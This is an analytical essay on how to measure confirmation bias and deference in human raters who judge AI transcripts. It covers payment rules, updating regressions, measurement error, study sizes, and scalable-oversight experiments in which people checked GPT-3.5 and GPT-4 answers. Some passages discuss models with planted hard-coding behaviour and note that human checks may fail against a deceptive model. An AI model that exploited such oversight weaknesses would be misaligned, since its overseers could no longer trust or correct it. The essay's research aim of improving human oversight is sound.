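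The lab can also test whether payment helps by running a pilot that randomly assigns raters to the payment rule or a flat fee, then comparing how often each group starts at the 0.75 or 0.25 that the tips imply. The pilot can't show how honestly raters report their later beliefs, because the lab doesn't know what those beliefs are. But a payment rule that leads people to misreport 0.75 is unlikely to produce more honest reports about a transcript.

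The design of the form still matters when raters are paid to report their true probability. Zihlmann (2026) found in *Compressed Beliefs* that the way the question was asked created an uninformative default, which shifted people's reports even when the incentives were sound.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking a simpler question when an exact probability isn't necessary. A lab could ask which model is more likely to have written the transcripts and pay $8 for the right answer. A rater who believes the probability is 0.70 has a 70% chance of winning if they answer honestly and 30% if they don't, so lying lowers their chance by 40 percentage points instead of one. But this question can't detect a rater's move from 0.75 to 0.86 after an ambiguous transcript, because they would answer "model A" both times. A study of confirmation bias therefore still needs probabilities, though they may be unnecessary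 in an audit meant only to determine whether a model needs further investigation.

### Paying on something that can be checked

All these rules need a fact that determines the payment. Even if nobody can agree on what a transcript shows, the experimenter knows which of the models with planted behaviours wrote it and can base the payment on that.

A single payment is weak evidence of how good a rater's judgment was. A rater who correctly reports a 0.25 probability of model A has a lower chance of winning if the answer turns out to be model A, and a biased rater who reports 0.12 does better than the accurate rater if the answer is model B. Honest and accurate reports win more often only over many rounds.

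The payment also penalizes confirmation bias only slightly. In the sequence of six transcripts, the unbiased rater given the tip for model A ended at 0.80 and the biased rater at 0.94. This difference lowers the biased rater's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, or 16 cents on an $8 prize. Such payment is unlikely to cure the bias, especially since biased raters think they are reading the transcripts correctly.

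A simpler rule is to pay raters more the closer their answers are to the correct probability, as Chan and colleagues did in their grid experiment. With real transcripts, though, the lab would be paying raters to guess the lab's own estimates of the likelihood ratios.

A lab studying a model whose character nobody knows can pay raters for predicting how often a behaviour appears in held-out runs, which are episodes of the same model that the raters haven't seen. In *Eliciting health beliefs*, participants divided 100 tokens between "yes" and "no" to show how likely they thought it was that a randomly chosen respondent to an earlier survey had reported catching flu. The researchers then drew one survey response and paid up to $20 under the quadratic rule. A lab could likewise ask raters how likely a randomly chosen held-out run is to show the behaviour, then draw a run and check.

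In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends asking about one random case rather than an overall frequency, because a belief about a frequency is a whole distribution. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 75% chance that the outputs come from model A, which shows the behaviour in 60% of runs, and a 25% chance that they come from model B, which shows it in 30%. Asked for the probability that a single run shows the behaviour, the rater should answer 0.525, which reflects their doubt about the model. If the lab instead pays a prize for guessing exactly how many of ten runs show the behaviour, the best answer is 6, the same as for a rater who is certain that the model is A.

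Charness and colleagues favour paying for exact counts because the rule is easy to understand. This may be better if raters struggle with probabilities, as long as the lab doesn't treat an answer of 6 out of 10 as a measure of how sure the rater is.

Someone still has to decide whether each held-out run shows the behaviour. This is simple if a program can check it, for example by looking in the log for a test that the agent claims to have run. If people or a language model label the runs, raters earn most by predicting those labels, including any mistakes. Held-out runs also can't settle questions about intent, because a thousand more episodes may be just as unclear about intent as the first.

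### Why paying for agreement can reward a shared bias

When a lab has no fact to check ratings against, it may want to pay raters for agreeing with each other. Suppose everyone has heard that a model is deceptive, and 80% of raters label an ambiguous transcript "deceptive". One rater sees no evidence either way. If the lab pays for matching another randomly chosen rater, this rater has an 80% chance of earning the bonus by writing "deceptive" and a 20% chance by writing "honest". The bonus therefore gives raters who know about the others' bias a reason to repeat it, even if they don't share it.

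Paying raters for being close to the average probability has the same effect. Charness and colleagues give the example of asking people how likely it is that God exists and paying those who match the average answer. Both atheists and strong believers would move their answers towards the middle, because they know most people hold less extreme views. Raters paid this way would agree more, and the lab might take this as a sign that the ratings had improved.

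An expert panel is a better standard only if its members know something the raters don't, or are free of the raters' shared expectation. Experts who have read the full training record may well know whether a model was trained to deceive. But if they have only read the same transcripts and heard the same rumour as the raters, they add little, and paying raters to match them rewards guessing what experts tend to think. If the lab uses a panel, the experts should label the transcripts blind, like the labellers in the two-model task.

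Paying raters for agreement makes more sense when the question is about what people think. Charness and colleagues consider it relatively well suited to measuring social norms. For example, a lab may want to know whether the public would find a reply offensive, and the answer depends on people's opinions. More elaborate payment rules exist for questions without a checkable answer, but Charness and colleagues describe most of them as extraordinarily difficult to understand.

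### Hedging across a sequence

A rater who reads six transcripts gives at least six reports about the same model. If the lab pays for all of them, the rater can hedge by using one report to insure against another. For example, if the rater believes throughout that there is a 0.70 chance it was model A, and the quadratic rule pays up to $1 a report, six honest reports earn $5.46 if it was model A and $3.06 if it was model B. Reporting 0.50 three times and 0.70 three times would instead earn $4.98 or $3.78. This halves the gap between the two outcomes and lowers the rater's expected pay by only 12 cents. But the experimenter sees reports that jump between 0.50 and 0.70, and may conclude that the transcripts changed the rater's opinion.

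If each report can win its own prize, a cautious rater still has a reason under the binarized rule to move their reports toward the middle of the scale, because they could win anywhere from zero to six prizes.

The usual remedy is to draw one report at random and pay only for that one. A low report on one transcript can't make up for a high report on another, since only one will count. Raters should know about the draw in advance but not which report it will select. This weakens the incentive to report each probability accurately. With one $8 prize for six reports, a 10-point misreport costs the rater little more than a cent on average. Raising the prize to $48 would restore the incentive of six separate $8 prizes at about the same total expense.

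The random draw for payment should cover everything that raters can earn money for. If the lab pays one bonus for correctly naming the model and another for the probability, a rater can name model A and then move the probability towards model B, to earn something either way. Charness and colleagues think that paying for only one of the two, chosen at random, probably reduces this hedging a lot, though they found no perfect solution. A rater can still hedge within a single report by moving it towards 0.50, as many participants in the urn experiments did.

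Raters should also learn the results only at the end. *How to reveal people's preferences* withheld feedback until the end of its experiment, citing evidence from Blanco and colleagues that hedging is a problem only when the opportunity to hedge is obvious. If raters learned after each round which model it had been and what their reports had earned, they would also gradually discover the payoffs that led participants in the urn experiments to misreport.

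## Telling bias from random error in the data

Raters who report their honest beliefs still make random errors, so an experimenter has to work out how much of the pattern in their answers is bias. Suppose each rater's error on a transcript, in log odds, is the sum of a part b that all raters share and a random part with standard deviation s (roughly, the typical size of the random errors). If a lab averages the answers of n raters, the expected square of the average's error is

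mean squared error = b² + s²/n

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 1.25 for one rater and 0.29 for 25. Another 75 raters would lower it only to 0.26, and no number of raters can lower it below 0.25.

The experimenter can estimate s from disagreement among raters, but not b, because an error that everyone makes doesn't cause disagreement. In the two-model task, the experimenter can estimate b by comparing the average answer with the correct one. But b includes every error the raters share, such as a wrong theory of how models behave or a reluctance to accuse a model of cheating, and it may not include confirmation bias. If half the raters have a tip for model A and half for model B, confirmation bias pushes their answers in opposite directions, which increases the scatter instead. To detect confirmation bias, the experimenter has to relate each rater's answers to that rater's prior.

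### The updating regression

Economists usually do this with a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. The standard form goes back to work by Grether in 1980. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues adapted it in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011) to give good and bad news separate weights, and Coutts followed them in *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (2017). For a study of confirmation bias, the separate weights should be for evidence that agrees with the rater's prior and evidence that opposes it:

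log odds after = δ × (log odds before) + β × (log of the likelihood ratio) + random error

Here β has one value for agreeing evidence and another for opposing evidence. Under Bayes' rule, δ and both values of β are 1. The table shows the change in log odds that other values would produce when a rater who starts at a probability of 0.75 (1.10 in log odds) reads one transcript. The likelihood ratio in favor of what the rater already believes is 2 for the agreeing transcript, 1/2 for the opposing one, and 1 for the neutral one.

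| Rater | Weights | Agreeing | Opposing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | All 1 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Conservative | Both β 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Neglects the prior | δ 0.8 | +0.47 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Confirmation bias, unequal weights | β 2 for agreeing, 0.5 for opposing | +1.39 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Confirmation bias, inflated prior | δ 1.2 | +0.91 | −0.47 | +0.22 |

Confirmation bias can therefore appear in the regression as a gap between the two values of β or as a δ above 1. The last column shows why the difference matters. A gap in β can't describe a rater who sees support for their belief in a neutral transcript, because the evidence in that transcript is zero and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. A δ above 1 can, but it implies that raters with stronger priors move further, whereas the biased rater in the six-transcript example moved just as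 far however strong their belief was. So a lab that uses ambiguous transcripts should add a separate term to the regression for how far raters move towards their own side after reading one.

Coutts's experiment shows how hard the weights can be to interpret. He asked 326 people in New York to estimate the probability of each of four events, such as a particular result from rolling dice or a score in the top 15% on a quiz. After their first estimate for each event, they received three signals about whether it had happened. Each signal was right two times in three, so its likelihood ratio was 2 or 1/2. Across all events, δ was 0.91, and the weights were 0.59 for signals that the event had happened ("yes") and 0.79 for signals that it hadn't ("no").

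Both weights are well below 1, which suggests conservatism. But in 41% of cases people gave exactly the same answer after a signal as before it, and when Coutts left those cases out, both weights were above 1. An average weight of 0.6 could therefore come from people who sometimes ignore a signal and otherwise overreact to it, rather than from people who consistently underreact. A lab should check how many raters didn't change their answers before it concludes that raters generally underreact.

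The gap between the weights for "yes" signals (0.59) and "no" signals (0.79) could be a sign of confirmation bias. Most of the events were unlikely and people's updated estimates averaged 34%, so a "no" usually agreed with what they already believed. Coutts suggests instead that people give less weight to whichever kind of signal they receive less often. Among people who received two "yes" signals and one "no", the weights were reversed, with 0.80 for "yes" and 0.56 for "no". That also fits confirmation bias, since two "yes" signals may have led people to think the event was more likely than not. Random error in people's first estimates is another possible explanation.

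### When raters misreport their priors by chance

Suppose raters' true priors are spread evenly around zero in log odds, and half of the variance in their reported priors is random error. Raters who report an unusually high prior tend to have erred upward, so their true priors are on average closer to zero than their reports. For example, raters who report +1.5 have an average true prior of +0.75.

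Suppose these raters follow Bayes' rule perfectly. After evidence worth +1, their average belief is +1.75, so they seem to have moved by only +0.25 from the prior they reported. After evidence worth −1, their average belief is −0.25, so they seem to have moved by −1.75. An experimenter who took the reported priors at face value would conclude that the raters gave opposing evidence seven times as much weight as agreeing evidence. In the regression, δ would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the experimenter would conclude that the raters neglected their priors.

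The same error can hide a real bias. Suppose the raters double agreeing evidence and halve opposing evidence, so that they really move by +2 and −0.5. From +0.75 they go to +2.75 or +0.25. Compared with the reported +1.5, these are changes of +1.25 and −1.25, and the raters look perfectly even-handed. (This ignores the few whose true prior was below zero, for whom the two kinds of evidence swap places.)

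Deleting answers that look like mistakes can make matters worse. Researchers often exclude people who move in the wrong direction because they assume these people misunderstood the task. If the true priors and the errors in the example both have a standard deviation of 1, about 36% of the unbiased raters who report +1.5 will seem to move the wrong way after agreeing evidence. If the lab deletes their answers, the average change rises from +0.25 to +0.67, while the average after opposing evidence barely changes. Because the result then depends on how much data the lab deleted, a lab should report its results with and without these raters.

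Random error in the reported priors might explain the whole gap between Coutts's two weights, although Coutts writes that correcting for possible bias in δ did not alter his results, which counts against this explanation. If his participants' true priors averaged −0.83 in log odds (a probability of about 0.30) and δ was 0.91 only because of this error, the regression would account for about 0.76 of the 0.83 and attribute the other 0.07 to the signals. Each "no" would then seem stronger by 0.07 and each "yes" weaker by 0.07. The true strength of a signal was 0.69, so each weight would be off by about 0.1, for a gap of about 0.2.

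### When imprecise reading looks like bias

Random error can also make an unbiased rater seem biased. Suppose raters misjudge a quarter of the transcripts that contain hard-coded answers and a quarter of those that don't. Model A writes hard-coded answers in 60% of its transcripts and model B in 30%. The raters will think they see hard-coding in 55% of model A's transcripts and 40% of model B's, so their impression of hard-coding has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2. Raters who know how unreliable their impressions are should give them less weight and rely more on their prior beliefs, which can look like confirmation bias.

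Such a rater will seem to cling to their prior. Suppose they have the tip for model A and start at 0.75, then read three transcripts without hard-coding. A precise reader would drop to 0.36, but the imprecise one will typically end at about 0.67. They are just as slow to accept evidence for model A. After three transcripts with hard-coding, they would typically reach 0.83, when a precise reader would reach 0.96. A rater with confirmation bias would be slow to accept only the evidence against model A, which is how this rater would appear to an experimenter who looked only at the first result.

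These raters also have good reason to use their prior when labeling unclear transcripts, so the two groups' labels will differ even if everyone then reports the correct probability. A difference in labels is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a difference in how far the raters' probabilities move.

Even conservatism can come from random error. Suppose a rater forms a probability by recalling similar cases and misremembers one in ten of them at random. The rater then reports a belief of 0.80 as 0.74 on average, because most of the recalled cases support the claim and so more of the errors lower the estimate than raise it. A transcript with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the belief to 0.86, which the rater reports as 0.79 on average. The reported log odds rise by 0.25 instead of 0.41, although the rater gave the transcript its full weight.

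### Designs that separate bias from error

Comparing groups with randomly assigned priors is the best protection against error in reported priors. Some raters given the tip for model A will report too high a prior and others too low, but these errors largely cancel in the group's average. If the group averages start at +1.10 and −1.10 and everyone then reads a transcript worth +1, Bayesian raters will average +2.10 and −0.10. The gap between the groups is 2.20 both before and after the transcript, so δ is 1. If half the variance in individual reports is error, a regression on those reports would still give a δ of 0.5.

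Statisticians would call the tip an instrument. It changes people's priors but is unrelated to the errors in their reports, so the experimenter can use it to isolate the part of the reported prior that isn't error. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, did this with 222 people in London and Berlin. In each of five rounds, a virtual die chose one of two urns, and the known chance of each urn ranged from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6 across the rounds. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. Participants reported a probability at the start of each round and after each of five draws.

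Barron's instrument was the belief a Bayesian would have held at each point, calculated from the assigned prior and the draws. In the ordinary regression, δ was below 1, which suggested that people neglected their priors a little. With the instrument, that sign of neglect disappeared. The weights on the draws were not reliably different from 1 with either method.

The instrument works only because Barron assigned the priors. A lab whose raters bring their own beliefs about a well-known model has no comparable instrument. As a partial substitute, the lab can ask each rater for their prior twice. If the two reports correlate at 0.5, about half of their variance is error, and the lab can correct the estimated δ by dividing it by 0.5. But raters who remember their first answer will repeat it, which inflates the correlation, so the correction will usually be too small.

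Both groups should also read the same transcripts, because the experimenter's likelihood ratios are only estimates. A transcript with an estimated ratio of 1 may really have a ratio of 1.2. If both groups read it, Bayesian raters in each group will move by +0.18, and the difference between the groups' changes will still be zero. If the groups read different transcripts, an experimenter could mistake a wrong estimate for bias.

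Raters should be compared by how much their log odds change, not by their final beliefs. In the six-transcript sequence, the gap in log odds between the unbiased raters was 2.2 both before and after reading, while the gap between the biased raters grew from 2.2 to 4.7.

Log odds exaggerate small slips near the ends of the scale. A rater who moves from 0.50 to 0.51 changes by 0.04, but one who moves from 0.98 to 0.99 changes by 0.70, as much as if they had read clear evidence. At 0 and 1, the log odds are infinite. Coutts dropped answers of 0 and 1, about 6% of the sample. When he replaced them with 0.01 and 0.99 as a check, people seemed less conservative. A lab should choose its rule for handling these answers before it sees the data. Priors of 0.25 and 0.75 with short sequences keep most raters away from the ends.

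Having a rater score the same transcript twice measures the rater's own random error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has twice the variance of a single error. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, the error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 1. This helps to identify imprecise raters, whose repeat scores should vary a lot. Imprecision is a weaker excuse for raters who give nearly the same score each time but still lean towards their prior. As with repeated priors, raters' memory of their first answer makes the error look smaller than it is.

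Mirrored sequences can show whether raters favour one answer regardless of their prior. In Barron's task, someone who starts with a 1 in 6 chance of the blue urn and draws a blue ball mirrors someone who starts with a 1 in 6 chance of the red urn and draws a red ball, so their answers should match apart from the colour. Barron used this to test for wishful thinking by paying some people a £10 bonus if the mostly blue urn was the right one. He made 45 comparisons between matched positions, within and between groups with different bonuses, and none showed a significant difference at the 5% level.

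The equivalent in the two-model task is to have raters with a tip for model A and raters with a tip for model B each read some transcripts that favour model A and some that favour model B, so that agreement with the prior is independent of which model the evidence favours. Suppose all raters are reluctant to accuse a model of cheating, and so give transcripts that show hard-coding, which favour model A, only half their proper weight. This looks like confirmation bias in raters with the tip for model B and like the opposite in raters with the tip for model A, so the two effects cancel when the lab averages the groups. Coutts's events didn't have this balance, so "no" was nearly the same as "agrees with the prior".

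Truly neutral transcripts give the clearest result because conservatism and overreaction have no effect when there is no evidence. Confirmation bias moves the two groups apart, but neglect of the prior moves them together, so a lab that finds no movement may have raters with both faults. Agreeing and opposing transcripts can't separate these faults if both act through δ, because the regression then shows only their sum. But if the neutral transcripts show no movement and the gap between the weights for agreeing and opposing evidence is large, the lab should suspect that the two faults are cancelling out on the neutral transcripts.

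A comparison task can also help show whether a bias is specific to the subject being judged. In Coutts's experiment, people who judged their own quiz result gave "yes" a weight of 0.59 and "no" a weight of 0.83, while people who judged someone else's gave them nearly equal weights, 0.71 and 0.73. The gap was even larger for one of the dice events, at 0.40 and 0.89, where nobody's ability was involved, so the quiz results alone are weak evidence that people are unduly pessimistic about themselves. Coutts therefore warns against treating such a gap as a reaction to good or bad news. If raters show the same gap with artificial signals as with transcripts, the lab has probably found a general habit of reasoning rather than a prejudice about AI models.

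### Missed and misread evidence

In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) used a spinning-wheel experiment to estimate directly how often people misread evidence. They extended Rabin and Schrag's misreading model to include signals that people miss. They estimated that participants acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals and misread 19% of those that contradicted their priors.

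If all signals are equally strong, we can convert these rates into regression weights. Participants took in 72% of confirming signals, so their average weight is 0.72. Participants took in the same share of contradicting signals but counted 19% of those for the wrong side. Each misread signal cancels a correctly read one, so the average weight is 0.72 × (0.81 − 0.19), or 0.45. A contradicting signal therefore had about 62% of the effect of a confirming one.

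An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Signal perception and belief updating* (2017), estimated that 65% of signals were missed and 17% of contradicting signals were misread. The published figures supersede these. The estimate for missed signals fell by more than half between the two versions, while the estimate for misread ones hardly changed. In the working paper's figures, a contradicting signal had about 66% of the effect of a confirming one, close to the published 62%.

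In the working paper, the researchers tried to distinguish missing evidence from misreading it by having 157 students in Rotterdam bet on how much of a hidden wheel was yellow and how much was brown. The students bet before any spins and again after each of three sets of three spins. They might choose, for example, between a bet that at most 12% of the wheel was brown and a bet that more than 12% was. From many such choices, the researchers inferred what share of yellow each student expected and how uncertain the student was.

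A tally of spins can represent these two quantities. Suppose a student's beliefs match a tally of three yellows and one brown, and the wheel then lands on yellow once and brown twice. A Bayesian's tally would become four yellows and three browns. A student whose new beliefs match five yellows and two browns has counted all three spins but misread one brown as yellow. A student whose new beliefs match four yellows and two browns has missed a brown. Missing a spin leaves the student more uncertain than they should be, while misreading one changes the expected share.

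This design separates the two faults well, but the evidence for misreading is weaker than the 157 participants suggest. There were only seven sessions, and everyone in a session watched the same wheel. In two sessions, the wheel landed on the same colour all nine times, so nothing contradicted the students' expectations. The working paper's list of results implies that a Bayesian would have seen only 15 contradicting spins across the other five. If students reacted oddly to one or two of those sequences for some other reason, the estimate would be off however many students watched them.

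The estimated share of missed spins also depended on the kind of bet. It was about 13 percentage points lower when people compared two bets on the wheel than when they compared the wheel with a deck of cards with known odds. Aydogan and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of unknown odds, which makes them look more uncertain about the wheel than they are. For misreading, the difference was 7 points with a standard error of 10, so it could easily be chance.

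A lab can't apply the tally method if raters give only a single probability that model A wrote the transcripts, because that answer doesn't include a separate measure of uncertainty. The lab would have to ask raters what share of a model's runs show the behaviour and how sure they are of that share.

### When one bias passes for another

Even with good data, a regression can attribute an effect to the wrong bias if the right one isn't in the model. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested this with 88 people who each did 30 tasks. In each task, they saw a few balls from an urn, estimated the percentage of red balls and stated how uncertain they were, then did the same after seeing more balls. The study then fitted several regressions to each person's answers, starting with one that included only the weights on the prior and on new evidence, and adding other biases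 in turn.

The labels that people received often depended on the choice of regression. When the regression included another family of biases, people who had been classed as overreacting to evidence lost that label in 32.5% of comparisons. The main reason was that many participants reacted strongly only when the last three balls were the same colour. Adding a term for such streaks removed 52% of the overreaction labels.

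Streaks could cause similar confusion with transcripts. After three transcripts in a row that show hard-coding, a rater probably believes in model A more strongly, so a fourth would both agree with their belief and extend the streak. If the rater reacted strongly to the fourth, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the agreement or the streak was responsible. The six-transcript sequence avoids this problem because it never has two of the same kind in a row. For random sequences, the regression should include a term for streaks.

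Confirmation bias was rare in this experiment, and it disappeared from the fullest regression under a stricter test. This is some evidence that people show little of it with coloured balls, but a ball's colour is unambiguous. Thirty tasks per person is also few for estimating around a dozen weights, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias.

It could also have found biases that weren't there. In the fullest regression, only one of the 88 people showed no bias. But a perfect Bayesian who faced twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level would fail at least one of them 46% of the time. A lab that wants to identify individual biased raters has the same problem, and may retrain people because of random error. Barron's estimates of the weight each person gave to new evidence ranged from about 0 to 3.5, with an average close to 1. Each person's estimates came from at most 25 changes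 of belief, so some of that spread must be random error. To find out how much, a lab could estimate each rater's weights separately from two halves of their data and see whether the same people stand out in both.

### How many raters a study needs

The simplest study gives each rater a tip and one neutral transcript, then compares the average changes in log odds of the two groups. Suppose the true difference between the groups is 0.3. This is a small bias, equivalent to one group moving from 0.75 to 0.78 and the other from 0.25 to 0.22. Suppose also that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of raters needed in each group is

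n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference the lab wants to detect quadruples the number of raters it needs, so detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 700 raters per group. With only 25 per group, the lab would detect a true difference of 0.3 less than a fifth of the time, so finding no effect in a study of that size would be very weak evidence that raters are unbiased.

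A study needs fewer raters if it measures each one more precisely. Suppose half of the variance in the changes comes from stable differences between people and half from random error on each transcript. If each rater judged four neutral transcripts instead of one, averaging the results would cut the random variance to a quarter, and 110 raters per group would be enough.

Giving each rater a tip for model A in one round and a tip for model B in another would help even more, because the stable differences then cancel. Under the same assumption, about 90 raters in total could be enough to detect the 0.3 difference, compared with 350 in the simple design. The rounds should come in random order so that practice or fatigue doesn't favour either tip.

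All these figures assume that the bias is equally strong on every transcript. In practice, some neutral transcripts are probably easier to misread than others. Suppose the difference between the groups averages 0.3 but varies across transcripts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a lab divides its raters among only five transcripts. With 175 raters per group, the chance of detecting the average bias drops from 80% to about 42%. Even with an unlimited number of raters, it would be only about 61%. With 40 transcripts and 175 raters per group, it would be 73%.

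A lab could instead treat its five transcripts as the only ones of interest and ignore the variation between them. It would then have its 80% chance of finding a bias if the difference on those five averages 0.3, but the result would apply only to those five. Drawing conclusions about ambiguous transcripts in general requires sampling many of them, and the analysis should treat both raters and transcripts as samples.

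## Experiments on people checking AI answers

Several experiments have tested how well people check the answers of an AI system that usually knows more than they do. They address part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how people will supervise models on questions that are too hard for the supervisors. Deference and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart in these experiments, because someone who accepts the model's answer may then interpret everything else they find as support for it.

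### When deferring looks like good judgment

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people working alone, and better than the model alone. They suggested that these participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

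Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suspect that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and so scores about 48%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%, without the person examining any of the model's arguments. If the model got 95% right, the same strategy would add only 1.5 points to its score, so the benefit shrinks as models improve.

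The evidence comes from 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It didn't appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They would seldom have known the answers to those questions themselves.

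This fits the simple strategy, but people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. So the reanalysis doesn't show whether questioning the model made people's answers worse or how much of the original benefit came from deference.

### Talking to a model that is right three times in four

For their preliminary study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, surgery and Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. Participants stated a probability before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and its answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read an argument for each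 answer, written by a language model.

Participants who didn't see the arguments were right 69% of the time, reliably less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, a difference from the model that could easily be due to chance. The study found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. Either group would have scored at least as well by accepting every answer.

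The arguments reduced how far people moved towards the model's answer, from 1.60 to 1.07 in log odds. Someone who started at a probability of 0.50 would reach 0.83 without the arguments and 0.74 with them. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had seen the arguments were also right more often when the model's answer was wrong. But the average squared error of people's final probabilities was slightly larger with the arguments (0.376) than without them (0.329), probably because the model was usually right, so trusting it strongly tended to make people more accurate.

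People had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. They moved by 1.51 towards its right answers and 0.80 towards its wrong ones. Of 192 conversations, Recchia and colleagues read the 72 in which the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer in the conversation, so these participants may also have been deferring to it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or combined what they learned from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

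Half the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model improved its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on 72 similar questions. Nobody succeeded, and knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect. The bonus also gave participants no reason to report their true probabilities.

### Twenty minutes of research on every answer

Participants in the main study had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. An early version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. Participants knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They stated a probability before seeing the model's answer, again after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online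 research. They weren't allowed to use chatbots for the research.

Half of them also received six research questions for each answer, which GPT-4 had written to help them check it. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of two verbs. This guidance didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% for people who received it and 74% for the control group. The guided group did reliably worse among the 67 people in the first wave of the study, but there was no such difference among the 39 in the second wave. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the twelve wrong answers thought that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

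Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. The two best got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but their results show that a determined searcher could find most of the answers.

After their research, people in both groups of the study were more confident in the twelve wrong answers than before. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, and suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

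The paper shows this rise in a graph without stating its size, so the table gives an estimate for the control group, based on the paper's other results. We split the change between reading and research by assuming that people initially moved equally far towards right and wrong answers. If they moved further towards right ones, the rise during research on wrong answers was larger than the table shows.

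| Average change in the log odds of the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the answer | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| After researching it | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.3 |

Research raised people's confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart. It is unclear why it raised their confidence in wrong answers at all.

### Whether confidence in a wrong answer should rise

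For some people it should. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who finds a contradiction should lower the log odds of the answer by 1.39, because the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.40. Someone who finds none should raise them by 0.41, because the ratio is 0.90/0.60. If the answer is wrong, 60% of people will find no contradiction and will reasonably become more confident in it. But the average change is still negative:

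0.60 × 0.41 − 0.40 × 1.39 = −0.31

This is true of any kind of evidence. Write the likelihood ratio for a finding e as P(e if right)/P(e if wrong). When the answer is in fact wrong, each finding turns up with probability P(e if wrong), so the average likelihood ratio is

Σ P(e if wrong) × P(e if right)/P(e if wrong) = Σ P(e if right) = 1

If some findings are possible only when the answer is right, the average likelihood ratio is below 1. The logarithm of a number is never greater than the number minus 1, so the average log likelihood ratio can't be above zero. It equals zero only if the research can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

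The test works whatever people's priors are, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how strong the evidence was, so an average rise in confidence on wrong answers counts against ideal updating. The test applies only to averages, not to individual participants. Several participants said they became more confident because they found nothing against the model's answer, which can be sound reasoning.

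Average confidence in wrong answers can also rise without confirmation bias, for example through bad luck with the questions. Although 106 people took part, there were only twelve wrong answers, and everyone searched the same web. Suppose a search finds mainly supportive pages for 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and mainly opposing pages for the rest. Even people who weighed the evidence perfectly would become more confident on average if at least six of the twelve wrong answers happened to have supportive pages. This would happen about 12% of the time, however many people took part.

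The web may also be especially misleading on these questions. Language models learn largely from web text, so GPT-4 may have got some questions wrong because popular web pages do. An ideal updater would therefore give less weight to pages that support the model's answer. Someone who overlooks this is mistaken about where the model's errors come from, which is different from having confirmation bias. Researchers could test whether the web is misleading by asking a larger group to research the same twelve questions without seeing the model's answers. If this group also drifted towards the wrong options, the web would be the likely cause.

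People may also overestimate how easily they would spot an error. In the example, suppose people believe they would find a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers but find one for only 15%. Their average change on wrong answers is then 0.85 × 0.41 − 0.15 × 1.39, or +0.14. Such an overestimate seems plausible for a non-expert who has 20 minutes to check a point of surgery or evidence law, and it would affect people who doubted the model as much as people who trusted it.

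### How much deference could explain

Deference could explain much of the rise. An answer from a model that is right 75% of the time should change people's log odds by 1.10, but by the table's estimates, reading the answer changed them by only about 0.8. People may have withheld some trust until they had checked the answer, then added it when their research was inconclusive. That would raise their confidence in wrong answers by about 0.3 during the research, even if they misread nothing. Participants didn't know the 75% figure, and anyone who took "most of the time" to mean 80% could have gone up by almost 0.6, which is more than the estimated rise.

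One participant described something like this, writing that after inconclusive research they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". An ideal reasoner would have trusted the model this much as soon as they saw its answer. The delay is a mistake, but it doesn't involve a biased reading of the evidence.

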